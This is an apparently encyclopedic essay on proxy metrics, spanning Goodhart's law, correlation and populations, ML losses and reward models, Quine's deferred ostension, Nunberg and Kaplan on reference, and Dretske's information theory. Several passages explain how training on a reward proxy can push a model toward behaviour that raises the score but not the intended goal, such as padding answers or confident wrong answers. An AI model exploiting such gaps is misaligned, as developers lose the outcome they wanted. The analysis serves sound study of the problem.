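# Proxy metrics and training signals as stand-ins for intended outcomes

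## What does it mean for a proxy to stand for a target?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about, called the target. Schools use test marks as a proxy for learning, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* adds step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Philosophers of language, climate scientists, test designers, medical statisticians and machine learning researchers all write about proxies, each group in its own vocabulary.

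People usually use a proxy because they can't observe the target in time or can't say exactly what it is. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) describes a general habit in research of translating a hard question into one that can be answered, which may differ from the question people wanted to ask. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, writing about psychology, argue that proxies also involve a tradeoff, because a number that is easier to understand may follow the target less closely.

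Here, "target" means the thing that a measurement is a measurement of, which is how writers on measurement use the word. Goodhart's law uses it in the opposite sense. In its best-known wording, the law says that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, and "target" there means the number people aim at, which is the proxy. Definitions of "proxy" vary too. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an output or property of an agent that a regulator uses to approximate a goal, where a regulator is anything that steers agents by incentives or selection. This definition covers an education ministry and its teachers, but a wider one is needed to include a fuel gauge, because nobody steers a petrol tank by incentives or selection.

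### Five cases

- The needle of a car's fuel gauge stands for the amount of fuel in the tank. A float rises and falls with the fuel, and a circuit turns the float's position into a position of the needle.
- The ratio of two oxygen isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) in fossil shells stands for the temperature of an ancient sea. Shells that grow in colder water hold slightly more of the heavy isotope.
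- Suppressed heart arrhythmia stands for a lower risk of death. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular beats die more often than patients without them, so a doctor may take a drug's success at suppressing those beats as a sign that the patient is safer.
- A passing test suite stands for working software. The tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.
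- A reward model's score stands for human approval. A reward model is a computer model that has learned, from a stock of human judgements, to predict how people would rate an answer.

Neth sorts proxies by how they relate to the value in question. Some are sensitive to only a subset of what matters, such as a test suite that covers only some inputs. Others include everything that matters but combine it too simply, as when someone adds two scores together because they don't know how to weight them. Still others measure something different that people believe correlates with the target, such as the position of a fuel gauge's needle for the amount of fuel, or an isotope ratio for sea temperature.

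The reward model's target, human approval, may itself be a proxy. Developers want approval mostly because they take it as a sign that the answer was good. If people approve of a confident wrong answer, a model that predicts their approval perfectly is an excellent proxy for approval but a poor one for correctness. So we can't judge whether a proxy is good without specifying its target.

### Reference, reliability, substitution

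Saying that a fuel gauge's needle "stands for" the fuel can mean that the needle is about the fuel (reference), that its position is good evidence of how much fuel there is (reliability), or that someone may pursue a high reading as they would a full tank (substitution). In everyday cases all three are usually true together, so it is easy to establish one and assume the others.

Suppose the needle jams at half. A driver with a nearly empty tank glances at it and passes the last petrol station. The driver now has a false belief about the fuel, and got it by reading a fuel gauge correctly. A scratch on the dashboard that happened to point at the same mark would have misled nobody, because a scratch isn't about fuel. The jammed gauge still is. Its reliability has gone completely, since the needle would sit at half whatever was in the tank, and its reference is untouched. (When the driver taps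 the dial and remarks on how much is left, the remark concerns the fuel and not the needle; the philosopher W. V. Quine called this sort of pointing deferred ostension.)

A measure can also be a reliable guide to something it doesn't refer to, or at least something nobody intended it to refer to. A trip meter counts kilometres, but a driver who resets it at every fill-up can use it to estimate how much fuel is left quite well, perhaps better than with a cheap gauge. The trip meter may then have become a second fuel gauge, but if so, the driver's habit made it one, since distance and fuel were already correlated.

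If correlation doesn't make a proxy stand for its target, what does? Discrimination law faces a version of this question, because lenders and employers may not use race or sex but can use traits connected with them. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) sorts the existing answers into statistical, explanatory and intentional ones. On one statistical view, from Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, a trait is a proxy for a protected trait when it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. Membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease predicts insurance claims in this way. A borrower's zip code is not a proxy for race on this view, because it also carries information about wealth. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson gives an explanatory account, on which a history of discrimination has to explain why the trait picks out the people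 it does. On her account a trait, like the jammed gauge, can be a proxy without any present correlation. The US Supreme Court has looked to intention, treating a trait as a proxy only when it is used for the purpose of selecting by the protected trait.

Each account fits some examples but not others, and Hellman concludes that the meaning of "proxy" depends on context, so nobody can settle it without asking what the concept is for. The parallel with measurement is only partial, because a bank that uses zip codes wants to know about repayment, not race, whereas someone who builds a fuel gauge does want to know about fuel. In both cases, though, the claim that two things are correlated is separate from the claim that one is about the other, and each claim needs its own grounds.

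A proxy can be reliable evidence of a target and still be a poor substitute for it. Suppose that pupils who have learned more score higher on an exam. (Whether the exam measures what it is supposed to measure is the question of construct validity.) The ministry then ties school funding to the scores, and teachers start drilling the question types that come up every year. Scores rise, but learning rises less or not at all. John and colleagues use this "teaching to the test" as a standard example of what they call proxy failure. The exam could have been good evidence of learning when the ministry adopted it. But there are ways to raise scores other than teaching the subject, and nobody had much reason to look for them while the scores were only evidence. Once teachers have found them, the exam also becomes worse evidence of learning.

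### Why a correlation always has a population

The letters U for the proxy and V for the target follow MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI alignment, of a paper on Goodhart's law. There V is the true goal and U a proxy "which was observed to correlate with V". The observing happened somewhere, and the definition of correlation keeps a place for it:

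$$\mathrm{Corr}_D(U,V)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(U-\mu_U)(V-\mu_V)\big]}{\sigma_U\,\sigma_V}$$

D is the population of cases, and 𝔼_D is the average over it. The μ's are the averages of U and V in that population, and the σ's are their standard deviations, which measure their spread. The result lies between −1 and 1. Every term is an average over D, so a different population may well give a different result, even if the instrument hasn't changed.

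For example, take a rental company whose fuel gauges all have a random error with a standard deviation of 3 litres, whatever the fuel level. Across the whole fleet, where fuel levels spread with a standard deviation of 12 litres, the correlation between reading and fuel is 12/√(12² + 3²), or about 0.97. Now look only at cars that customers have just returned nearly full, with a spread of 1 litre. The correlation is 1/√(1² + 3²), about 0.32. The gauges are the same gauges. (For the jammed needle σ<sub>U</sub> is zero and the correlation has no value at all, though the needle is still about the fuel.)

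Whether a proxy stands for its target depends on the conditions as much as on the population. Ancient geographers used latitude as a proxy for climate, dividing the globe into bands of heat and cold. A review of Melissa Charenko's *Climate by Proxy* in the London Review of Books recalls that English colonists found Massachusetts did not have the climate of Rome, though the two are at about the same latitude. Latitude does affect climate, but winds and ocean currents also matter, and they differ between the two coasts. The rule that geographers had drawn from one part of the world therefore worked poorly in another.

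*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a baseline way of behaving. To count as a proxy, a quantity must correlate positively with the target over the situations and actions that the baseline behaviour produces. In the paper's example, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The target is a short total commute, and a designer might choose average speed as the proxy. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. In situations that the baseline never produces, the definition allows the proxy and the target to differ by any amount.

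### Loss, reward and the rest of the vocabulary

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs the model on examples, computes a score and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score. Programmers write this procedure rather than writing the desired behaviour by hand.

When the score measures error it is a loss, and training makes it small. In the example that LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives, a model guesses the label of a picture, and the loss measures how far the guess is from the right label. For numerical predictions a common choice is the mean squared error,

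$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2,$$

where the y<sub>i</sub> are the true values and the ŷ<sub>i</sub> the predictions. If a model predicts 18 and 25 degrees for two days that turn out at 20 and 25, the squared errors are 4 and 0, and the loss is 2. A loss close to zero counts as success, but as LaCroix points out, that success is relative to the metric and to how well the metric stands in for what the designer wanted.

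Reinforcement learning doesn't need a list of right answers. The system acts in an environment (a game, a road network, a conversation) and receives a number, the reward. It chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, usually written π, and training adjusts the policy to make the reward large over the long run. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* recommends treating the reward, in many cases, as a proxy U for a true objective V, rather than as the definition of what the system is for. The designer chooses U with V in mind, but V is not part of the calculation that adjusts the system's parameters.

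Nobody knows how to write the reward for a chatbot as a formula, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the verdicts. The reward model's score then serves as the reward when they train the chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It uses two stand-ins, a loss that measures how well the reward model fits the recorded verdicts and a score that takes the place of verdicts nobody has given. People compare only answers that an existing version of the chatbot produced, so those answers are the population D for which a well-fitted reward model's score should correlate with approval.

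A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare finished models. The same software tests could serve as a benchmark or as a reward, but they change the model only when used as a reward.

### Four uses

The requirements for a proxy depend on how it is used. The least demanding use is reporting a state. A driver sees a fuel gauge reading u and wants to know the likely fuel level V given that U = u. To estimate it, the driver needs to know how readings relate to fuel levels in similar cars. The gauge can be inaccurate, as long as the driver knows how to correct for the error, such as when it always reads a tenth low. A climate scientist who uses a fossil shell to infer past climate needs the same kind of knowledge, but the calibration is harder.

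A proxy can also be used to compare candidates. Someone sees that U is higher for program A than for program B and concludes that V is higher too. In one respect this requires less than reporting does, because an error common to both candidates cancels out. But the relation between U and V has to be the same for each candidate, and it won't be if the person who wrote program A had seen the tests beforehand and the person who wrote program B had not. When the comparison is between averages, a strong correlation between U and V isn't enough. *proxymate* (2026), which presents a software package for checking proxies, notes that estimates from a strongly correlated proxy can still be systematically off. This can happen when the proxy looks accurate on each case that someone has checked, but those cases don't represent the population.

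A proxy used to choose an intervention needs to predict how the intervention will change the target. The doctor who prescribes the heart drug needs its effect on irregular beats to track its effect on survival. Patients with fewer irregular beats live longer, but this difference between patients doesn't show what happens when a drug removes the beats. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) judges a short-term metric by how closely the treatment effects observed on it follow the true effects on the long-term outcome. A proxy can correlate with a target because they share a common cause, even if changing the proxy doesn't change the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Length then correlates with quality, but padding an answer doesn't improve it.

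Training a learner is the most demanding use, because the procedure goes on changing behaviour in whatever direction raises U. The designer would like the policy that is best by the proxy to be best by the target as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation in some reference population doesn't establish this. In symbols,

$$\pi^\star\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]\quad\text{does not in general imply}\quad\pi^\star\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V].$$

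The superscript π means that these averages, unlike the earlier ones, are taken over the situations the policy itself brings about, so changing the policy may also change the population. In the traffic simulator, the designer saw that higher speeds went with shorter commutes when people drove, but training rewards any way of driving that raises the average speed, including ways no human driver has tried. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is explicit that this doesn't mean every proxy becomes harmful under training, or that more training always makes things worse. But evidence for using average speed as a reward has to come from the kinds of driving that training might produce, and records of current human driving cover only some of those.

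## When someone points at a proxy, what do they refer to?

When a driver taps the fuel gauge, a passenger easily understands that the driver is talking about the petrol, but philosophers of language disagree about how this works.

In "Ontological Relativity" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1968), Quine discussed ostension, which means explaining or indicating something by pointing at it. The ostended point, as he called it, is where the line of the pointing finger first meets an opaque surface. He began with direct ostension, in which the term the speaker is explaining is true of something that contains this point. When a parent points at an apple and says "apple", the ostended point is on the apple's skin, so the ostension is direct.

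Quine called ostension, or pointing, deferred when the thing referred to doesn't contain the point where the line of the finger stops. His first example was pointing at the gauge, and not the gasoline, to show that there is gasoline. The line goes through the glass and stops at the face of the dial, outside the gasoline. The same gesture can be direct or deferred depending on the word being explained. Pointing at grass to explain the adjective "green", which is true of green things, is direct because the grass is green and contains the point. If "green" is instead the name of the colour itself, the pointing is deferred because a colour is an abstract object and contains no points.

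Quine remarked that deferred ostension comes naturally when we have a correspondence in mind. His other example comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel assigned a number to each symbol and formula of a formal language so that he could treat statements about formulas as statements about numbers. Suppose such a scheme gives the Greek letter alpha the number 7. A logician with the scheme in mind can point at an alpha on a blackboard and say "seven". Quine counted two deferrals here, one from the chalk mark to the letter (an abstract object that all written alphas have in common) and one from the letter to its number. A student who doesn't know the numbering would point at the same mark in the same way and say "alpha".

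People do this with instruments too. A driver who points at the fuel gauge and says "eighty kilometres" is using the needle to refer to the remaining fuel, and the fuel to refer to how far the car can go.

### Sepia and gavagai

Even in direct ostension, where the speaker points at the thing itself, the learner has to work out how much of the area around that point the word covers, and how different another thing can be before the word no longer applies. If the word is for things we can count, she also has to learn where one ends and the next begins.

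Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that a learner can interpret any ostensive definition in more than one way. If someone points at two nuts and says "that is called 'two'", the learner may suppose that "two" names this particular group of nuts. He thought such a definition helps a person who already knows roughly how the word is used. For example, someone who knows that "sepia" is a colour word can learn which colour it is from one brown photograph.

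Quine thought that the learner of "sepia" could manage with less. Nobody has to tell her that it is a colour, if she has enough examples. She sees the word applied to a photograph, a bottle of ink and a coat, and people correct her when she applies it to a grey coat of the same cut. Eventually she drops the hypotheses about shape and material. This is ordinary induction, and like all induction it depends on an inborn tendency to find some things more alike than others. Without that tendency no number of samples would favour brownness over some odd grouping that happened to fit them all. (What a trained system makes of its examples is a question of the same kind.)

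Quine claimed that simple induction from samples isn't enough to learn "gavagai", a word he introduced in *Word and Object* (1960). In his example, a linguist is learning a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might apply to undetached rabbit parts, or to rabbit stages, meaning brief slices of a rabbit's life. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one, so further pointing doesn't help. All the rabbits in the world together fill exactly the same scattered region of space and time as all the undetached rabbit parts or all the rabbit stages, so the three translations differ only in how they divide that region into units. Enough samples will teach "sepia" because, like "water", it has no units to get wrong.

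To find out whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a part of one, the linguist can point at the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Since an ear isn't a foot, a yes would rule out parts, but only if she has correctly translated "same" into the speaker's language. If the expression she uses means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker will say yes even if "gavagai" applies to parts. She can test her translation of "same" only by relying on her translations of other expressions, such as plurals and numerals, which she could also adjust. Quine argued that more than one complete set of translations would fit everything the speakers do.

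Experiments can help settle what people refer to when they point at a gauge, unlike in Quine's "gavagai" case. Suppose that someone who has never seen a car watches drivers point at a fuel gauge and say "low" or "plenty". They could be talking about the angle of the needle, the height of the float, the fuel, or the distance left to drive. These all rise and fall together, so more pointing won't tell her which. But she can jam the needle at half, drain the tank, tell the driver what she has done, and see whether he takes back "plenty". He will, which rules out the needle. Nobody can remove the undetached rabbit parts and leave the rabbit, and Quine's claim is that no experiment would settle which of them "gavagai" refers to.

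### Proxy functions

Quine later gave a more general argument that uses what he called proxy functions. Take a one-to-one function *f* that assigns to every object *x* under discussion a stand-in *f*(*x*). Now reinterpret the language. Each name that referred to an object refers to its stand-in, and each predicate *P* becomes a predicate *P′* that applies to exactly the stand-ins of the things *P* applied to:

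$$P'(f(x))\ \text{ is true exactly when }\ P(x)\ \text{ is true.}$$

Relations such as "heavier than" change in the same way. A simple sentence such as "*a* is *P*" then keeps its truth value. So do sentences that begin with "every" or "some", because each old object has exactly one stand-in and each stand-in belongs to exactly one old object. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts, so it doesn't change either. Every sentence therefore keeps its truth value, although it is now about different things.

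For instance, suppose a rental company's records speak only of its cars. Let *f* take each car to its registration number, and let "is red" now mean "is the registration number of a red car". "The Fiat is red" is now about a number, and it is true in exactly the cases where it was true before. Quine had a stranger example, which assigns to each physical object the whole of the rest of the universe. The word "rabbit" then applies to everything except some particular rabbit, and people go on saying "there's a rabbit" on the same occasions as ever. (In the 1968 article he used proxy functions mainly for reducing one theory to another, and there the function didn't have to be one-to-one.)

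Quine uses "proxy" in a different sense from the one that applies to a fuel gauge. His stand-in doesn't have to correlate with the original or have any causal connection with it, and people don't use a car's registration number to find out whether the car is red. The sentences match because Quine defined the new predicates to make them match. A fuel gauge can be wrong because its mechanism can fail.

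Quine concluded that reference is inscrutable. He meant that the facts about what people say, and when, fit more than one assignment of objects to their words, and that no further fact determines which assignment is right. He didn't deny that rabbits exist. In *Quine on Matters Ontological*, Gibson separates Quine's claims about how theories come to have objects, which include the inscrutability of reference, from his view of what exists, which includes ordinary physical things.

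Quine himself raised an obvious objection. If the argument works for a foreign language, it also works for my neighbours' English, and then for my own. There would then be no difference, even in my own speech, between referring to rabbits and referring to rabbit parts. That is absurd, and it would also undermine the argument, which assumes that difference.

Quine's reply was that reference makes sense only relative to a background language, just as a body has a position only relative to a system of coordinates. Given a particular way of translating, we can say in English that "gavagai" refers to rabbits. To say what the English word "rabbit" refers to, we would need another background language, and so on. In practice, he wrote, we stop by "acquiescing in our mother tongue". Someone who finds the original conclusion absurd may feel that this only describes how we stop asking what words refer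 to.

For a driver and a passenger, though, taking "fuel" at face value is good enough. They share a language, so the reference of "fuel" is no more doubtful than that of any other word they use. Quine's argument doesn't explain how a passenger who sees the driver point at a dial understands that the driver means the petrol rather than the dial.

### Nunberg's index

In *Indexicality and Deixis* (1993), the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg gave an account of how people can point at one thing and refer to another. He looked at indexicals, words such as "I", "we", "this" and "tomorrow" whose reference depends on the occasion. Most earlier theories assumed that an indexical refers to whatever its meaning picks out in the situation, such as the speaker for "I" or the thing pointed at for "that". Nunberg called the thing that the word or gesture picks out the index, and argued that it serves as a pointer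 to what the speaker means, which may be something else.

On his account, the meaning of an indexical can have up to three components. A deictic component leads from the utterance to the index. A classificatory component describes the thing meant, for example as singular or plural, animate or inanimate. A relational component limits how the index and the thing meant can be connected.

The word "we" has deictic, classificatory and relational components. Its deictic component picks out the speaker, as "I" does. Its classificatory component requires a plurality of people or other animate beings, so a homeowner can't say "we were undamaged by the quake" about herself and her house, unless she is joking. Its relational component requires the speaker to belong to the group. If a teacher asks a child about a permission form that only her parents are supposed to sign, the child can't answer "we haven't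 signed it yet". But the teacher can point at the child and tell a colleague "they haven't signed the form", meaning the parents. According to Nunberg, this is because "they" has no relational component, so it can refer to anyone with an obvious enough connection to the person pointed at.

These components still don't determine which group the speaker means. Nunberg quotes a sentence from a biology textbook in which "we" refers first to scientists, then to humanity, then to the writer and reader. The speaker is the same throughout, and readers have to work out each group from the context and the writer's purposes.

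Nunberg's example of a car key is the closest to pointing at a gauge. One parking attendant hands the key to another and says "This is parked out back." The key is the index, but he means the car. Nunberg supports this with grammar. If the one key fits two cars, the attendant will say "*These* are parked out back", because the plural agrees with the cars. He could add "which is a blue Chevrolet", but not "which I just had duplicated at the locksmith", even if he had just had the key duplicated.

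The choice between "this" and "that", however, depends on how near the index (the object pointed at) is. A shopkeeper points first at a sample plate in front of her and then at one across the room, and says "These are over at the warehouse, but those I have in stock here." She uses "these" for the plates that are further away because their sample is nearer. So a single word can carry information about both the object she points at and the objects she is talking about.

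Nunberg had once analysed "I am parked out back" in the same way, with "I" referring to a car, but here he gave up that analysis. A driver with two cars behind the building doesn't say "we are parked out back". In his revised view, "I" refers to the driver as usual, and "parked out back" shifts in meaning to something like "having a car parked out back". The shift works only for properties of the car that matter to its owner. A mechanic who holds up a key can say "this was supposed to be returned a week ago", but the owner would sound odd saying "I was supposed to be returned a week ago". By the same reasoning, a driver who announces "I'm nearly empty" is probably talking about herself, and one who taps the gauge and says "that's nearly empty" is talking about the tank.

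Nunberg's rough condition for pointing at one thing, the index, to mean another is that everyone involved knows how the two are related, and that knowing this helps to tell the intended thing apart from others the speaker might mean. Someone can hold up a newspaper and say "Murdoch bought that for $10 million", meaning the company that publishes it. The same remark about a novel usually fails, since people don't tell publishing houses apart by their individual novels. It can work with a dictionary, because the publisher is responsible for the dictionary's content.

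The fuel gauge meets the condition easily. Everyone in the car knows that the dial measures this car's tank, and the car has only one tank. The driver may also be referring to something other than an object. Ruys, in *Deferred reference across categories*, points out that demonstratives can stand for places, manners, degrees and amounts, as when someone says "she was this tall". If the driver taps the dial and says "we have that much left", he is referring to an amount. If he taps it and says "that's broken", he probably means the dial.

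### Is the deferral part of the meaning?

There is some disagreement about whether the step from dial to tank belongs to semantics, the study of what expressions mean by the rules of a language, or to pragmatics, the study of what listeners work out from the circumstances and the speaker's purposes. The philosopher François Recanati put it in pragmatics. In his view, an indexical has a basic interpretation in which it refers to a particular individual, and a listener may then move beyond that interpretation through an optional process.

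Nunberg objected that the basic interpretation sometimes makes no sense. His example came from a student newspaper published on the Friday before classes began: "Tomorrow is always the biggest party night of the year." If "tomorrow" referred to one particular Saturday, "always" would have nothing to range over. He also argued that the process can't be purely pragmatic, because it would then work just as well for names and dates, and nobody can say "Saturday, September 14, 1991 is always the biggest party night of the year" to mean the Saturday before classes.

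Stokke (2008), in *Interpretation and Indexicality*, defends Recanati against both arguments. Stokke mainly discusses Nunberg's example of a condemned prisoner who says "I am traditionally allowed to order whatever I like for my last meal" and means condemned prisoners in general. Nunberg would say that "I" can't refer to this one man, because "traditionally" needs many instances. Stokke sees no conflict, since we also combine names with such adverbs, as in "Nunberg usually makes good points". This reply seems less convincing for "tomorrow", because a particular Saturday comes only once, whereas a person can make good points on many occasions.

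These examples all involve speakers who mean something general, so resolving the dispute over them may not settle what speakers refer to when they point at keys and gauges. In *Pointing at Jack, Talking about Jill*, Borg (2002) considers deferred uses more broadly and argues that a semantic theory has to treat them exactly as it treats perceptual uses, in which a speaker points at the thing she means. Many other theorists class deferred uses as non-standard or figurative.

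One reason to agree with her is that normal and deviant uses are hard to separate. The philosopher David Kaplan imagined someone pointing at a flower and saying "he has been following me around all day", meaning the man who bred it, and called this way of pointing deviant. Nunberg replied that the remark sounds odd because few people know who bred which flower. Nobody finds it odd when someone points at a painting and says "Now he knew how to paint goats!", although the grammar is the same. A rule that excluded the flower example would also exclude the painting example, unless it listed the acceptable connections one by one.

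This dispute matters less to someone reading a gauge than one might expect. Stokke reports that Recanati counted the deferred interpretation as part of what the speaker says, not as something merely hinted at. So on either theory, if the needle has jammed at half, the tank isn't half full, and the driver taps the gauge and says "that's half full", he has said something false about the tank.

### Carnap's picture

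Kaplan also invented the best-known test of what fixes reference. In his paper "Dthat" (1978), he imagines pointing behind him, without turning round, at the place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung. He says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. But someone has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. Kaplan concluded that he had referred to the picture of Agnew and said something false about it, because he had pointed at that picture, regardless of what he believed was hanging there.

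By 1989, Kaplan had changed his theory and held that the speaker's "directing intention" fixes the reference, while the pointing only makes this intention visible to others (Borg, 2009, *The Place of Referential Intentions in Linguistic Content*). It isn't obvious that the new theory gives a different answer about which picture the speaker referred to. He intended to refer to the picture he was pointing at and also to his picture of Carnap. He thought these were the same picture, so he never had to choose between them.

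Borg argues that a gesture can't determine what a speaker refers to without an intention, because the same physical movement could point at a dog, its collar or its colour. Howard Wettstein, whom she discusses, thought that other cues could settle the reference. On his view, if the speaker goes on to say something that could only be true of a person, and only one person is in range, then the speaker is referring to that person.

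Borg's counterexample is a case of deferral. In a conversation about employers, someone points at a woman and says "that person has done a lot for race relations", meaning the woman's boss. By Wettstein's cues, the referent would be the woman, the only person in range. The connections that speakers can use in this way seem unlimited. Someone who points at a painting may mean the artist or the person who hung it, and someone who points at a face on television may mean the cameraman. Borg says that even if we had a complete list of such connections, only the speaker's intention could determine which one applied.

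But a speaker's intentions don't always settle what she refers to either. Borg describes a group of people admiring a red Porsche when one of them says "that is my favourite car" and privately means a white Jaguar round the corner. It's hard to believe that she has referred to the Jaguar, and none of the others will accept it if she says so later. A defender of intentions can reply that only communicative intentions count, which on a natural reading are those the speaker could expect her audience to recognise. Or they can reply that she did refer to the Jaguar and merely failed to communicate it. The first reply seems better because it also gives a sensible answer about Kaplan's wall, where a visitor can see which picture he is pointing at but not what he believes about it.

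Strictly, Kaplan's original sentence is about a picture, so it is a case of direct ostension in which the speaker is mistaken about what he is pointing at. In Nunberg's deferred version, someone points at a picture of Carnap and says "He was the greatest philosopher of the twentieth century." If we swap the pictures again, the index is a picture of Agnew, and the usual route from a picture to the person it shows leads to Agnew. A visitor would probably guess that the speaker had Carnap in mind, but would still tell him that he was pointing at the wrong man. With deferral, the speaker may be mistaken either about what he is pointing at or about what it is connected with.

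(Borg herself accepts that intentions help to fix reference. Her proposal is to keep the question of how a word gets its reference apart from the question of what a listener must grasp to understand the sentence, so that semantics doesn't have to include a theory of reading minds.)

### Two tanks

A gauge can go wrong in the second way. Suppose a lorry has two fuel tanks and two dashboard dials labelled "front" and "rear", but a mechanic crossed the wires and nobody has noticed. The driver points at the "rear" dial, where the needle is close to the bottom, and tells her colleague "that one's nearly empty". In fact the rear tank is full and the front tank is nearly empty.

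Her remark was about the rear tank, and it was false. Both people in the cab can see the label, and both make the ordinary assumption that a dial belongs to the tank named on it. If she stops and asks her colleague to fill "that one", he will take the hose to the rear tank, and she will agree that she meant that tank. Someone might say, by analogy with Agnew's picture, that she was talking about the front tank, because the dial is connected to it. But the visitor could see Agnew's face, and neither person in the cab can see the wires.

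Because the wires are crossed, the needle on the dial labelled "rear" has been following the level in the front tank. What a reading carries information about depends on the wiring and the float, whatever people mean by their remarks. Suppose another mechanic discovers the mistake and tells the people who read the dials. They can then point at the "rear" dial to talk about the front tank, even though nobody has touched the wires. If the mechanic had instead uncrossed the wires and told nobody, their remarks would still have been about the tanks named on the labels, and from then on would have been true.

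## What makes an instrument reading evidence about something else?

In the lorry with the crossed wires, the needle on the "rear" dial followed the level in the front tank, whatever the people in the cab meant when they pointed at it. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to define this relation, in which the state of one thing carries information about another, without mentioning what anyone means or intends. He published his definition in 1981, and Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates it. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

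$$P(s\text{ is }F\mid r,k)=1\quad\text{and}\quad P(s\text{ is }F\mid k)<1,$$

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For instance, Dretske's petrol gauge carries the information that he has some petrol left only if, given the reading, it is certain that he has some.

On Dretske's account, then, there is no false information. A fuel gauge needle jammed at half carries no information about the tank, even when the tank is half full, because it would read half at any level. Dretske required the signal to depend lawfully on its source. The thermometer in his room carries information about his room and not about yours, even if both are at 72 °F, because only a change in his room would have changed the reading.

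Dretske had several reasons for requiring certainty. Suppose a probability of 90 per cent were enough. A signal that made it 91 per cent likely that the tank has fuel and 91 per cent likely that the battery is charged would carry each piece of information, but it might not carry the information that both are true, because the probability of both could be as low as 82 per cent. Dretske also thought that copying should preserve information. If a dial copies the position of a float and a clerk copies the dial reading into a log, the log should carry whatever information the float did. With any threshold below 100 per cent, small chances of error at each step can add up until the log no longer meets it. Finally, he didn't see where a lower threshold could be set, since someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

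### Channel conditions

Certainty seems too much to ask of any real instrument, because the spring behind the needle might weaken, the resistance of the wires might change, or a prankster might interfere. Dretske answered that we work out the probabilities with certain conditions held fixed, which he called the channel conditions. He compared this to our use of the word "empty". A refrigerator can be empty although it contains air and dust, because we don't count those as things when we ask whether there is anything in it. Similarly, we don't count a spring that behaves like putty as a possibility when we ask what a reading shows. He admitted that deciding what is stable enough to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.

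Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected that certainty is still too strict. Physicists who count particles with a Geiger counter expect some false alarms and some misses, and it would be absurd to conclude that their experiments convey no information. When Dretske wrote that an attendant who consults a pressure gauge knows the pressure in the boiler, Suppes replied that the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads. Scientists have developed a theory of error since the eighteenth century because even the most carefully built instruments make some errors whose causes nobody can identify. Holding the gauge's spring fixed doesn't remove these errors. Kraemer (2015), in *Natural probabilistic information*, notes that critics doubt whether nature contains many relations as strong as the one Dretske required.

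Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, therefore drops the requirement. On his account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs whenever it changes the probability of that state, relative to some background data *d*:

$$P(s\text{ is }F\mid r,d)\neq P(s\text{ is }F\mid d).$$

Scarantino distinguishes how much a signal changes the probability of a state from how probable the state is after the signal. Suppose 2 per cent of a rental company's cars come back nearly empty. The low-fuel light is on in 90 per cent of those cars and, because of faults, in 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 cars, 20 are nearly empty and 18 of these have the light on, but so do 49 of the other 980. The chance that a car with its light on is nearly empty is therefore 18 in 67, or about 27 per cent. The light doesn't carry the information that the tank is nearly empty by Dretske's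 definition, but it carries quite a lot of information about that by Scarantino's (log₂(0.27/0.02), or about 3.7 bits, on the measure he favours). Even so, a mechanic who assumed the tank was nearly empty would usually be wrong.

This seems closer to how people use gauges, but it still depends on channel conditions. The figures of 90 and 5 per cent come from a record of cars whose lights worked in a certain way, and they don't apply to a car with a different sensor. The calculation can include faults that occur at a known rate, but a fault nobody has thought of gets a probability of zero, as it does in Dretske's version.

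### How thermometers got their numbers

A fuel gauge's needle can carry information about the fuel without anyone knowing it, but drivers can use that information only if someone has worked out which reading corresponds to which amount. This is easy to do, because an engineer can pour measured litres into the tank and mark the dial. Nobody could calibrate the first thermometers this way, because there was no other way to measure temperature yet.

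To measure a quantity *X* that we can't observe directly, such as temperature, we infer it from a quantity *Y* that we can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. This requires a law *X* = *f*(*Y*). To test a proposed law, we would have to compare values of *Y* with values of *X*, but we need the thermometer because we don't already have values of *X*. Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), calls this the problem of nomic (law-related) measurement. It is also known as the coordination problem.

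The choice of law made a large difference. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, with equal degrees in between, and still disagree in the middle of the scale. In a table from 1836 that Chang reproduces, when the mercury stands at 50, the alcohol stands at 44 and the water at 26. At most one of these liquids expands evenly with temperature, and finding out which one seemed to require a thermometer that people already trusted.

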